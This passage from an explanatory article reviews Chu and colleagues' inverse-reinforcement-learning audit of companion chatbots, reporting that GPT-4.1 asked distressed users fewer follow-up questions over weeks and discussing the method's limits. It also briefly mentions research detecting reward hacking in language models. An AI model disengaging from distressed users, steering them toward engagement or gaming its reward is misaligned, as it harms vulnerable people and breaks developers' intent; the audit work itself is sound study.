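Only the GPT-4.1 study followed the same people over time. When users were distressed by something within themselves, the estimated chance of a follow-up question fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points from the first week to the fourth. When the distress had an outside cause, that chance fell by 6.5 points a week. For distress from within, replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became more common, rising by 3.7 points a week.

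Across all conversations, boundaries accounted for 55% of the growth in that last type of reply, referrals for 37%, and challenges to what the user had said for only 8%. These shares are rough because the first week contained just 21 such replies. Chu and colleagues interpret the trend as gradual disengagement from distressed users.

The researchers checked whether the users had changed instead. The mix of message types stayed about the same from week to week, and holding it fixed made almost no difference to the trend, but the content of messages within each type could have changed. The chatbot also remembered earlier sessions, so by the fourth week it may have asked less because it already knew more. A referral may also be the right reply to someone whose distress has lasted a month, and the study didn't assess whether individual replies were appropriate.

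A simpler analysis of the raw reply frequencies, without IRL, confirmed the fall in questions when distress had an outside cause. For distress from within, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant, so the largest number in the trend is one of the less certain ones.

Differences between kinds of user are even less certain. When distress had an outside cause, GPT-4.1 asked follow-up questions 27 percentage points less often of people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Replika asked such people questions about distress from within 26 points more often. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Only five subgroup differences passed their strictest statistical test, and all five were between topics of conversation rather than kinds of user.

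### What the audit can and can't infer

Chu and colleagues stress that their method describes how a deployed chatbot behaves and can't recover the objective its developer trained it on. The behaviour comes from the trained model, its instructions and any safety filters together. Suppose two companies' apps ask distressed users questions, one because questions keep people typing and the other because therapists recommended it. If both ask equally often and users react the same way, IRL will infer the same reward function for both.

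The method also doesn't infer anything about what users value. If the algorithm assigned a high reward to agreeing with Ana's beliefs, that would mean the chatbot tends to agree with her, not that she wants this or benefits from it.

Even the chatbot's reward function is ambiguous in the way described earlier. With five types of message, the policy leaves five numbers undetermined, and only a penalty on large rewards fixes their values. The paper therefore sensibly reports policies and gives little weight to the rewards behind them.

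A policy can also be estimated by counting how often the chatbot gives each reply to each type of message. Overall, IRL predicted replies in new conversations about as well as smoothed counts did. It did better where data were scarce, as with statements of belief on Character.AI, which had only 32 turns to learn from. This matters in a safety audit because dangerous moments are rare. But most of the findings would probably have been similar without IRL.

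A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply did better than either, predicting the right type of reply 5 to 18 percentage points more often than models that used only the user's latest message. This contradicts the Markov assumption behind the fit, because the chatbots' replies depended on information that the five states leave out.

The states also leave out how long a conversation has lasted and whether the user is about to leave. The audit therefore can't show whether a chatbot behaves as though longer conversations were its goal, the main question for someone worried about engagement. Another auditor could add those details to the state or, with access to the chatbot, test directly how its replies change when the user says she has to leave.

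Chu and colleagues warn that someone could use inferred policies to keep vulnerable users engaged, and they released only averages for each platform.

### Inferring the reward of a language model

Other researchers have applied IRL to language models to study their training, and Chu and colleagues cite two examples. In *Insights from the Inverse*, which first appeared in 2024, Joselowitz and colleagues try to reconstruct a model's training goals. In *IR³*, Beigi and colleagues (2026) use IRL to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in ways its developers didn't intend.

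This work has an advantage over any attempt to infer Ana's values, because a developer who trained a model knows the real reward function and can compare the inferred one with it. A close match still wouldn't show that the method works on people, since a developer can run a model in as many situations as they like, while Ana has only one evening a day. A poor match would be more informative. If IRL can't recover a known reward function from a model that can be tested without limit, there is little reason to trust it to recover an unknown one from a person.
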